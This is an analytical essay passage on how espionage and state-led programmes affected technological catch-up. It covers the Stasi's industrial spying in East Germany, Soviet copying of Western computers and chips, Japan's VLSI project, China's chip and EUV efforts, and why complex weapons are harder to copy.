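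- P is the difference between West and East German patent applications per million euros of output. It stands in for research spending, for which no consistent figures exist.
- θ measures how strongly large gaps tend to shrink by themselves, as Gerschenkron's advantages of backwardness would predict.
- λ gives each industry its own trend, π covers whatever affected all industries in a given year, and ε is everything else.

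In the published version, ρ is −0.052, according to Glitz and Meyersson's appendix. Industries received an average of 1.5 items per million euros of output, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A rise of one standard deviation therefore reduced the log gap by about 0.073, which means that the ratio of West to East German TFP fell by about 7 per cent in three years. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports this effect as 7.3 percentage points.

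With only 16 industries, a pattern like this could be due to chance. To allow for this, the study uses a bootstrap, which re-estimates the equation many times on artificial versions of the data. If spying had no effect, a result this strong would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

### Instruments and placebo tests

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. If it concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, the regression would overstate the benefit of spying. The regression would understate the benefit if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were falling behind, or if there was more to steal from innovative West German industries.

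Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that changed the flow of information for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Glitz and Meyersson used two. The first is the group of informants already active in 1970. The Stasi could hardly have placed them with the 1980s in mind, and it could not easily move them to another industry, since most had specialised training and a career inside one company. So the study uses where these informants worked in 1970 to predict later inflows of information.

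The second instrument is the sudden end of reports from productive informants. Some retired, lost their jobs or came close to exposure, so the Stasi stopped receiving their reports whether or not it still wanted the information.

The first instrument gives an effect of −0.072 and the second −0.120, so the main estimate may understate the effect. But the bootstrap shows that each result would have about a 15 per cent chance of arising if there were no real effect, so they are weak evidence on their own. The second instrument would also exaggerate the benefit if West German counterintelligence had cracked down on spies in industries that were about to advance quickly, though the economists found no sign that it did.

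They also ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where spying should have made no difference. East Germany did not share its stolen information with Western countries, so the inflow should be unrelated to those countries' productivity relative to West Germany's. In the June 2017 version, they tested 18 of these countries. Some estimates are positive and others negative, and only Luxembourg's is significant even at a lenient threshold, in the wrong direction. Chance alone would produce about that many significant results. The American estimate is larger than the East German one but far too imprecise to be informative, so the combined estimate for all 18 countries, which is small and insignificant, is a more useful check.

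The published appendix shows that the main result is fragile in other ways. The effect shrinks to −0.032 when measured over one year instead of three, and to −0.034 over five years, and neither estimate is significant. The effect also becomes insignificant when the inflow is measured per worker instead of per euro of output. Dividing by output is a little risky, because an industry that had a bad year would seem to have received a lot of information per euro, and its later recovery would look like a benefit of spying. Including the starting gap in the equation should remove much of this problem, and using output from three years earlier still gives a significant effect of −0.041. Spying very probably helped, but the estimated size of the benefit depends a good deal on the method.

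### Which information helped

From 1980 the Stasi graded many incoming items from one to five. The June 2017 version uses these grades and gives each ungraded item its informant's average. Only 2.8 per cent of the graded items got the top grade, but each closed the gap by roughly 70 times as much as the average item. Items graded "valuable" or "average", which made up nine in ten, had no detectable effect.

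Hindsight can hardly explain this, since evaluators in the late 1980s typically graded an item about four months after it arrived, too early to see any effect on production. But oddly, low-graded items also seemed to help, and items that evaluators had deliberately left ungraded seemed to widen the gap. The figure of 70 should therefore not be taken literally, though the published article also concludes that relatively few good items produced most of the benefit.

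Stolen information was also more useful in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. The June 2017 version divides its observations into four groups by the size of the starting gap.

| Starting gap | Effect of spying on the gap |
|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.388 |
| Second smallest | −0.128 |
| Second largest | −0.065 |
| Largest | −0.032 (not significant) |

Glitz and Meyersson suggest that East Germany had more absorptive capacity in those industries. Research on ordinary R&D, by contrast, has tended to find larger returns in industries that are further behind. Perhaps published science and trade help beginners more than secret documents do, because secret documents come without anyone to explain them.

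The Stasi nevertheless aimed most of its effort at electronics, where East Germany was far behind. West German TFP in electronics was 376 per cent higher than East German TFP in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. The June 2017 simulation suggests that without spying the 1989 gap would have been 562 per cent. The spies delivered so much information about electronics that even a small effect per item added up.

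Those figures mean that spying raised East German productivity in electronics by about 28 per cent. ITIF (2020), citing another version of the working paper, gives 41 per cent. By either estimate, spying slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West in this industry but did not stop it.

### How much the gap would have grown

The June 2017 version says that without spying, the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, and the published article says that the East-to-West ratio would have been 13.3 per cent lower. These are different measures, but the estimate also grew between the two versions.

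The 6.3 figure comes from a rise of 0.061 in the log gap, which means that the West-to-East ratio would have been 6.3 per cent higher. Describing this as "percentage points" is imprecise. West German TFP was 189 per cent above East German TFP in 1989, and a ratio 6.3 per cent higher would have put it about 207 per cent above, a difference of 18 points. The published article uses the East-to-West ratio, which would have been 5.9 per cent lower under the 6.3 per cent estimate. The published estimate is more than twice as large. The estimate in the August 2017 version (Meyersson and Glitz, 2017), a gap 9.5 per cent larger, falls between the two.

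The main coefficient barely changed between June 2017 and publication, from −0.049 to −0.052, so most of the increase probably comes from how the economists simulated an East Germany without spies. A rough calculation supports this. In the regression, spying narrows the gap every year, but a smaller gap also shrinks more slowly by itself, so the benefit eventually levels off. It levels off at the average inflow times the effect of spying, divided by θ:

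1.52 × 0.052 ÷ 0.564 = 0.14

If the log gap is 0.14 larger, the East-to-West ratio is about 13 per cent lower, almost exactly the published figure. The June 2017 simulation used a θ of 0.498 and a smaller coefficient, 0.027, which measures the effect of spying on East German productivity alone. With these values, the same formula gives 0.083. That version also assumed that East Germany would have done more research of its own without spies, making up about a quarter of the loss and reducing it to 0.061.

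In the 2017 data, East German industry's TFP was about 35 per cent of West German industry's in 1989. A ratio 13.3 per cent lower would have been about 30 per cent. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, cite the study as showing that East Germany "kept pace" with West German industry through espionage, which greatly overstates East Germany's performance.

The equation also implies that the benefit fades. If the spies had stopped, East German industry would have lost more than half of its gains from them within three years. Errors in measuring the starting gap would make θ look larger than it is, so the true decline was probably slower, but East Germany still had to keep stealing to hold its position.

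ITIF also reports that an €11 million programme produced gains of €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. But the cost seems to be one year's operating budget, judging by what the HVA's last head told a parliamentary committee, while the gains built up over nearly two decades. The Stasi itself claimed a benefit of a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year at the end of the 1980s, which at the unofficial exchange rate is about a twentieth of the June 2017 estimate. The Stasi may have counted only direct savings, but it had an incentive to exaggerate, so its lower figure is a reason to doubt the very high returns.

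### Less research at home

Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the published appendix, an increase of one standard deviation in the inflow is associated with about 0.2 fewer applications per million euros of output over the next three years, a large drop given that East German industries averaged 0.31. West German patenting did not change.

Economists call this crowding out. A factory manager had little reason to pay for research if the Stasi could supply the results for free. The Stasi estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending. But patent counts may exaggerate the decline in research, because an engineer who spends a year getting a stolen design to work may do difficult and useful research without inventing anything new enough to patent.

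The appendix reports a positive estimate for the effect of stolen technology on East Germany's exports, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Macrakis's harsher verdict

The historian Kristie Macrakis reached a much more negative conclusion after more than a decade of work on Stasi databases, including the one in this study, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired, East German Spy Records Reveal* (2017). In a 2008 book, she argued that the Stasi's scientific spying ultimately failed because science needs openness and the spies brought secrecy. In her account, the state's own ability to invent suffered as it put more resources into stealing technology.

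She told *Science*, in remarks reprinted by the website OODA Loop, that spying had worked well at first. East Germany "reinvented" polyurethane and copied the IBM 360, which the Soviet Union also cloned. But in the late 1970s and 1980s the country turned to advanced computing, and its memory chip project needed vastly more spying and embargoed equipment. She said East Germany might have "caught up a little bit", but called the computing effort "a fiasco".

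Macrakis thought stolen science could sometimes be useful. In a 2009 essay for *Nature*, Macrakis wrote that parts of the Japanese electronics industry had turned secret information into products far more skilfully than East Germany did during the Cold War. Japan also had a much stronger economy.

Macrakis and the economists were largely answering different questions. Macrakis asked whether spying had made East Germany a successful technological power, which it plainly had not. Glitz and Meyersson asked how much further behind the country would have been without it. Electronics supports both views, because the gap there grew despite an enormous theft of information but would probably have grown far more without it. Across all 16 industries, the gap narrowed slightly, from 210 per cent in 1972 to 189 per cent in 1989. Meyersson seems to agree with Macrakis about the limits of spying, since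 he told *Science* that it is "a way to keep up" and "not a strategy to become a world leader".

Macrakis may also be right about damage that the regression can't detect. The term π removes anything that affected every industry in the same year. If dependence on theft made East German science as a whole more secretive and less inventive, the loss wouldn't show up in the results. And if the state took good engineers from other industries to work on stolen electronics, the damage to those industries would make spying look more effective, because electronics is measured against them.

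After German unification in 1990, East German firms lost their informants and had to compete with Western firms that had decades of experience in research. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that reliance on spying may have worsened the collapse of East German industry, but they do not test this.

### How far the result carries

East Germany had a planned economy throughout the period, so the study cannot estimate what planning contributed or how useful the same secrets would have been to private firms. Its estimates may also attribute to spying some of the effects of other state help. TFP accounts for the number of workers and the amount of capital in an industry, but not for whether the industry got the best engineers or the most foreign currency. Electronics was a political priority and probably got both. Excluding electronics barely changes the TFP result in the June 2017 version, but in the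 published appendix it reduces the effect on output per worker by about a third and makes it statistically insignificant.

The study covers 16 civilian industries and leaves out purely military items, even though "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the database. Productivity would also be a poor measure of a strategic breakthrough. A country's first atomic bomb adds almost nothing to measured output, however much it changes the country's position, so the 13.3 per cent cannot be used to estimate the years saved on a weapon.

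East Germany was also an unusually good place to run spies from, since it shared a language and a border with its main target. The embargo left it few legal ways to get the technology it stole. A country that can buy foreign machines and send students abroad may gain less from each stolen document, though computer intrusion has since made stealing much easier.

Victims of industrial espionage may now lose more than West Germany did. East German spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity, probably because firms from the two countries seldom competed for the same customers. Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 publicly known incidents aimed at American firms, and China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of them. Targeted firms' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years of a successful theft, while failed attempts had no such effect. Firms and prosecutors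 probably publicise the more serious thefts, so the typical loss may be smaller.

Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that the thefts increased China's share of export markets. They are less sure of this result, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spies had failed. Even if it is right, Chinese firms could have gained in their home market, which export figures do not cover.

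## State-led catching up in computers and chips

East Germany fell further behind in electronics even though its spies stole more about electronics than about any other industry. The Soviet Union had the same problem on a much larger scale. It had matched the American atomic bomb in four years with a stolen design and a crash programme, and in the 1970s and 1980s it again combined theft and central direction, this time to copy Western computers and chips. But Western firms kept improving their products, and the Soviets never caught up. Japan did catch up in chips, with a state project that left far more to private companies. China is now trying to catch up too.

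### The decision to copy IBM

In April 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union had designed some good computers of its own, but programs written for one usually didn't run on another. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a copy of the System/360, called Ryad, with its Eastern European allies. One good reason to do this was that a copy could run the huge stock of programs IBM and its customers had already written.

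In 1970, the State Planning Committee called for a 260 per cent increase in computer production over five years (Leese 2023, *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*). The factories could not make that many, so the government bought Western machines, which were available because relations with the West had improved. It then stopped most independent Soviet work on computers.

Copying also meant waiting for IBM. The first System/360 machines reached customers in 1965, and IBM announced their successor, the System/370, in 1970. The first Ryad computers appeared in about 1972, so they were already a generation old. Soviet engineers moved on to copying the 370. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985), which drew on Soviet data obtained by Western governments, reproduces one of the engineers' requests from the mid-1970s. They wanted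 documents on three models of the 370, none older than 1974, and news of IBM's next projects.

A home-grown Soviet computer would have had to pass through the same ministries and factories as the IBM clones, although historians often treat the decision to clone IBM as the great mistake of Soviet computing. By Leese's account, those ministries often refused to cooperate. The Soviet military built three separate warning networks for air defence, missile defence and space. When the military computer scientist Anatoly Kitov proposed in 1959 that the armed forces share their computers with civilian planners, he lost his post and his party membership. Soviet engineers also kept some ability to design their own computers, and built an original large one, the Elbrus, for the most demanding work.

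### Line X and the Farewell documents

In 1970 the Soviet leadership reorganised its scientific spying under a new branch of the KGB, Directorate T, whose officers abroad were called Line X. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss recalls some of their methods from his time on the staff of the US National Security Council. Line X placed its people in Soviet delegations that toured American firms, and one visitor to Boeing put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Another delegation, made up of leading scientists and managers from the Soviet electronics industry, got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip firm to the tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object.

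American officials only suspected an organised campaign until 1981, when French intelligence gained a source inside Directorate T. The source, Vladimir Vetrov, whom the French code-named Farewell, was an engineer who evaluated stolen material. He photographed about 4,000 KGB documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers at ten stations in the West and provided over 100 leads on the people those officers had recruited. A column in the Taipei Times (2004) concluded that the United States was "in an arms race with itself" because the Soviets had stolen so much.

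According to the Pentagon paper, a Military Industrial Commission gathered requests from 12 industries, set aside about half a billion roubles a year to meet them, and divided the work among the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and other agencies. From 1976 to 1980 these agencies fully met more than 3,500 requests, about half of them for the electronics and communications industries. Weiss writes that Line X obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what it sought, but the Pentagon's figure for all the agencies is about a third in any one year. Weiss may have counted several years together, or Line X may have done better than the rest.

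About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents that arrived each year were unclassified, so much of this was not espionage, although governments or companies restricted some of the unclassified documents. A separate programme bought manufacturing equipment in bulk, often illegally through intermediaries. By the early 1980s it had acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. In one year in the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating wafers, the thin discs on which factories make chips.

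The Farewell documents also gave the Americans a list of what the Soviets still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the head of the CIA, that the agency supply Line X with goods that would pass inspection but fail later. By Weiss's account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. NATO countries also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

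A more dramatic story holds that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Thomas Reed, a former colleague of Weiss, told it in a 2004 memoir. Arena's *Stealing Like a State*, a magazine essay on industrial espionage, repeats it as fact and calls the blast the largest non-nuclear explosion ever observed from space. Weiss mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. He was proud of the operation and had little reason to leave out its greatest success, unless it was still secret. A retired KGB officer from the region denied the story, and nobody has published documents that confirm it, so it is best treated as unproven.

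### Why copied chips arrived late

To make a chip, a factory grows a very pure silicon crystal, slices it into wafers, and builds up a circuit on each wafer in layers, using light to print each layer's pattern. Someone with a finished chip can open it and trace the circuit, but it is much harder to work out how the factory made it. In 1976 an American panel led by the electronics executive J. Fred Bucy concluded that reverse engineering was a poor way to acquire technology, and that the West should worry more about passing on know-how.

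Soviet engineers were good at copying American chips, but they could seldom reproduce one exactly. Their KR580IK80A was a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, and even its part number imitated Intel's. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) explains that they adapted American designs to suit Soviet manufacturing. Design institutes and factories also coordinated badly, so engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before the factory could make it.

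The Soviet Union next needed materials pure enough for chips. Before 1980 it bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon abroad, and when Western governments restricted the sales, it kept buying through intermediaries.

A factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, shows how much materials mattered even when the technology was bought rather than stolen. The Soviets bought the entire plant from a Japanese firm, with full documentation, to make a kind of computer memory that stored data on magnetically coated wires. The firm handed it over in December 1976, the same year it stopped making this kind of memory itself. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5 per cent of its capacity for that period. The CIA blames the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

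Even with good materials, many chips fail because a speck of dust or a flaw in the crystal can ruin them. The share that work is the yield. If flaws are scattered at random, a simple model gives

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American factory has one flaw per square centimetre and a Soviet factory has five. For a chip of a quarter of a square centimetre, the American yield is 78 per cent and the Soviet yield 29 per cent. If the next chip is twice as large, the yields fall to 61 and 8 per cent. The Soviet factory has got no dirtier, but it now gets about a seventh of the American yield, where before it got more than a third.

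This helps to explain why so many Soviet microprocessors spread one processor over several simpler chips. The CIA attributes the practice to weak manufacturing. Western and Japanese firms never split processors this way with some of the technologies the Soviets used, because it was inefficient.

Chip factories improve their yield largely by making a lot of chips, because high volume quickly shows which steps are causing failures. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. So the Soviets had fewer chances to learn, and their low yields in turn kept output down.

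Western equipment helped the Soviets, but they needed new equipment for newer chips. They acquired and copied an American memory-chip tester, which the Pentagon estimated saved them several hundred person-years of work. They would have needed a different tester for the far more complex chips that followed. In 1985 the Pentagon expected the gap to widen, because engineers copying these chips would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and work out how they fitted together. The Soviet lag in computers also slowed progress in chips, because engineers had fewer computers to help with design.

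### How far behind the Soviets were

The CIA compared the dates when equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached customers.

| Technology | Soviet lag around 1985, in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Magnetic core memory | about 5 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | 10 or more |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery could consist of a handful of unreliable machines. The CIA thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several more years to the gap.

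The Pentagon paper, published six months later, gives a similar lag of four to six years for microelectronics as a whole, down from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s. It attributes most of the improvement to Western manufacturing equipment. The Pentagon wanted tighter export controls, so it had reason to stress Soviet gains. Still, if the paper was even roughly right, buying and stealing brought the Soviets much closer for a while. The CIA expected them to fall further behind during the rest of the 1980s. According to Weiss, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser Roald Sagdeev wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. It isn't clear how Sagdeev measured this.

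A constant lag in years also becomes a larger gap in capability as the technology improves. The capacity of memory chips was quadrupling about every three years, so a country four years behind had chips with roughly a sixth of the leader's capacity. When the leader's best chip held 64,000 bits, the follower's held about 54,000 fewer, and when the leader's held a million, the gap was about 840,000.

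### One bomb and millions of chips

The Soviet lag in microprocessors was four to six years, not much longer than the four years between the American and Soviet atomic tests. But a copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, whereas by the time a copied chip reached a Soviet factory, Western firms were selling something better. With good intelligence and strong direction in both cases, the Soviet state could catch up on a single fixed device but not with an industry that kept improving.

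The moving target can't fully explain the Soviet lag, though. American companies put less effort into magnetic core memory in the 1970s as they switched to semiconductors, yet the CIA believed that the Soviet lag stayed at about five years. American nuclear weapons also kept improving after 1949, but the Soviets had a modern hydrogen bomb by 1955.

Production volume was probably just as important. A state that needs a few bombs can pay any price for them, check every part and throw away the bad ones. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its top military and civilian projects, but that other users would face shortages. Officials' fear that people might use computers against the regime also limited the market. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, told an American visitor that small children in the United States played with computers, while his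 defence ministry didn't have one in every office.

Frey (2025) blames central control more directly in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*. He argues that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, but that exploring new technology takes many independent experiments. His example is Zelenograd, the Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley, where officials in Moscow directed the research, whereas Silicon Valley's engineers moved freely between start-ups trying different things.

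Frey is persuasive about invention, but the Soviets were copying IBM and Intel, and he expects central planners to do well at that kind of catching up. CSIS reports that by 1991 the Soviet Union had the world's largest scientific community. It also had some hands-on American expertise at the start, because two former members of the Rosenberg spy ring had, by Weiss's account, set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. State money doesn't explain the difference either, since American defence and space contracts paid for much of Silicon Valley's early growth. But the American government spread its contracts among competing suppliers, while a Soviet factory that met its quota with poor chips didn't risk losing business to a competitor.

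### Japan's VLSI project

Japan also had to catch up with a technology that kept advancing, and it succeeded. In 1976 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five rival companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, into a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technology of putting far more components on each chip. The project cost about 70 billion yen. The government paid roughly 40 per cent, which the companies had to repay only if they profited from the results.

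About 100 researchers from the five companies worked in a joint laboratory, mainly on problems common to all five companies, such as printing finer patterns and growing better silicon. Most of the money funded work in the companies' own laboratories, and the companies competed with each other to develop and sell chips. The project led to around 1,000 patents. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms dominated the world market for memory chips.

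People who credit the state point out that rivals would hardly have shared a laboratory without pressure from MITI. The shared research also helped Japanese equipment makers, which made Japan less dependent on American machines. Others reply that the five companies were already strong, spent heavily on chips outside the project, and could use those chips in their own computers and consumer products. They could also license American technology and buy American equipment openly. They stole some of what they needed too. In 1983 Hitachi pleaded guilty in an American court over a scheme to obtain IBM's secrets.

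The companies probably deserve more of the credit, because Japan won in memory chips through cheap and reliable manufacturing, which the joint laboratory did not do. Frey cites the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that about two-thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving production processes, while American firms concentrated on new products. The joint research may still have helped, since nobody can say how quickly the companies would have caught up without it.

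Japan also benefited from the predictable progress of memory chips, since a government can direct research much more easily when it knows how a technology will improve. Chipmakers expected each new memory chip to hold about four times as much as the last, so MITI could choose sensible research topics years ahead. From the 1990s most of the gains in computing came from software and the internet, and Frey argues that the close coordination that had helped Japanese firms refine hardware now held them back.

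### China's chip funds and Huawei

China has set up three national funds for its chip industry: one of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, one of 204 billion in 2019 and one of 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $100 billion in all. The funds mainly buy shares in companies. Local governments and state banks provide additional money.

According to Arena, China has avoided the Soviet mistake by giving companies in favoured industries cheap capital and then making them compete to survive. Its main example is Huawei, which received an estimated $75 billion in state support over three decades, including cheap loans and government contracts. Huawei started by reselling other firms' telephone equipment and copying Western technology, and by 2012 it was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. Arena also reports that the same policies have produced huge overcapacity and many firms that can't service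 their debts.

Competition of this kind is less evident in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for about $250 million each. It has never sold one to a customer in China, because the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the exports. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret Chinese government project to get around this restriction, based on the accounts of unnamed people who knew about it.

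Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across China. By early 2025 a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that nearly filled a factory floor. The machine produced EUV light but had not made any working chips by December 2025.

The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. China had been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). People close to the project said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been almost impossible without the ASML veterans, which fits the evidence that practical skill moves with people. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while a camera films each desk. The project salvages some parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries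 that hide the buyer.

Chinese engineers have also stolen from ASML. Arena reports that former ASML employees at an American start-up, XTAL, took more than 2 million lines of control software. But an ASML machine contains nearly 100,000 components from more than 5,000 suppliers, and a former ASML engineer won't necessarily know how a supplier makes its parts. The prototype's greatest weakness is its optics, a component ASML buys from the German company Carl Zeiss.

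The project also shares some of the practices that slowed Soviet work. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, so none of them knows what the others are doing. The CIA listed this kind of secrecy among the causes of the Soviet lag because it led people to duplicate each other's work.

### From a prototype to volume production

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype EUV machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers did not sell commercial chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. China should need less time, because it knows that the method works and has ASML's machines to copy. However, a laboratory can make a few working chips long before a factory can run the machine day and night with a good yield.

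The public evidence from late 2026 suggests that China is still far from volume production. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October that China was developing EUV lithography. His confirmation makes the Reuters account more credible but does not show how well the prototype works. The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source and claimed that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the light source three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines have needed around 250 watts or more.

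*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and can attract funding by publicising prototypes. The experts' doubts are compatible with the 2030 target, because the prototype could make a working chip years before China has a machine that a chipmaker would want to buy.

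China has got further with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer several times. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass production, which meant about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's five a year with ASML's 130. The Chinese machines still need testing and, according to Potkin's source, are far from matching ASML's.

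How much this matters depends on what China wants the machines for. A few expensive, unreliable ones could supply the armed forces with chips if the West cut off everything else, much as the Soviet Union found enough computers for its most important projects. To supply AI companies that compete with American ones, China would need many machines with high yields. ASML is already selling a more precise generation of EUV machines. Chinese chipmakers still buy large numbers of foreign DUV machines, and China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026.

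## Why complex weapons are harder to copy

Soviet engineers could trace the circuit of an American chip and still lack the materials and factories to make it well. Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and Mauro Gilli of ETH Zurich think that countries trying to catch up now face the same difficulty with advanced weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) disputes the common assumption that a rising power can quickly and cheaply copy its rival's best weapons. Gilli and Gilli argue that Germany could do this before the First World War, as could the Soviet Union under Stalin, but that weapons have since become so complex that latecomers gain much less from being able to copy.

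### More parts, special machines and scattered knowledge

By their figures, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible clashes grows much faster than the number of components, because n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An aircraft with 300 components has about 45,000 pairs, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, so these numbers greatly exaggerate the extra work, but they help explain why fitting everything together has become so hard. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview for The Diplomat that even a perfect part may corrode because of the part next to it.

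Software makes complex weapons even harder to copy. The F-4 Phantom fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 stealth fighter has 1.7 million and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million. In an earlier article, *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-22 would have about 10,000 defects and the F-35 about 33,000.

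A century ago, a country catching up could use its ordinary factories to make weapons. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, started work on aircraft engines in the First World War and was delivering a very reliable one within a year. Modern weapons need much more specialised skills and machines. A stealth aircraft becomes easier to detect on radar if three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch.

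During the Cold War, the Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Gilli and Gilli use this case to show that stolen information can be useless without the right industry. But a follower can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks, if it can find a willing seller. In the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviets sufficiently accurate machines with Norwegian control systems, and American officials believed that Soviet submarines became quieter as a result.

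Gilli and Gilli argue that complex weapons are harder to copy because the relevant knowledge has become more tacit and many people now hold small pieces of it. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Even Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, one of the most celebrated aircraft designers, believed that the F-117 would never fly because its shape was so inefficient. It flew because dozens of other people had spent over twenty years developing software that could constantly correct its flight. A defector from a project like this can bring only a fraction of what another country needs to copy it.

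Even the United States has lost knowledge of this kind. In the 1990s and in 2005 it repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads that it had made in the 1980s. It succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million. Almost all the experienced staff had left and few written records remained, so the loss of tacit knowledge was only part of the problem.

### Germany and HMS Dreadnought

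Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany's imitation of a British battleship with China's imitation of an American fighter. They chose a Chinese case in which copying should have been easy. China could hack its rival's computers, attract foreign investment and buy foreign technology. Its military spending rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's doubled between 1890 and 1916. If theft and globalisation make copying easier, China should have had less trouble than Germany.

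Britain's HMS Dreadnought entered service in 1906 and made every other battleship obsolete. Its main armament was entirely big guns, and steam turbines made it faster than older ships. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of serious experience building warships and little access to British designs. It had known since 1903 that an all-big-gun ship was coming, but its shipyards kept drawing older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, feared that better ships would cost too much, and he even obstructed German research on turbines.

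Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany nevertheless caught up within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were building modern turbines without foreign partners. The German navy bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own and found that the two performed about equally well. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their target. Hit rates also depend on training, visibility and range, so this is only rough evidence that the technology was equal.

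Germany was not a typical follower, though, because it was already ahead of Britain in some of the industries that mattered most, even though it lacked experience with battleships. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour, and Germany's chemical industry gave it better propellants. China in the 1990s had no comparable strength in aircraft. Some of the contrast between the two cases may therefore come from how far behind each country started rather than the weapon's complexity.

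### China and the F-22

The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 stealth fighter followed in 2017. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers broke into American defence servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. In 2016 a Chinese national, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to steal military aircraft data. National Security Journal points out that no public case shows which stolen files went into the J-20.

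The best evidence that China struggled comes from engines. A fighter like the F-22 needs engines that can sustain supersonic flight without wasting fuel and redirect their thrust for tight turns. China spent about $22 billion developing military engines between 2010 and 2015. But the engine intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft entered service with an older, weaker one. China had similar trouble with less advanced aircraft. The Chinese engines in its copy of Russia's Su-27 at one point needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for those in the Russian aircraft.

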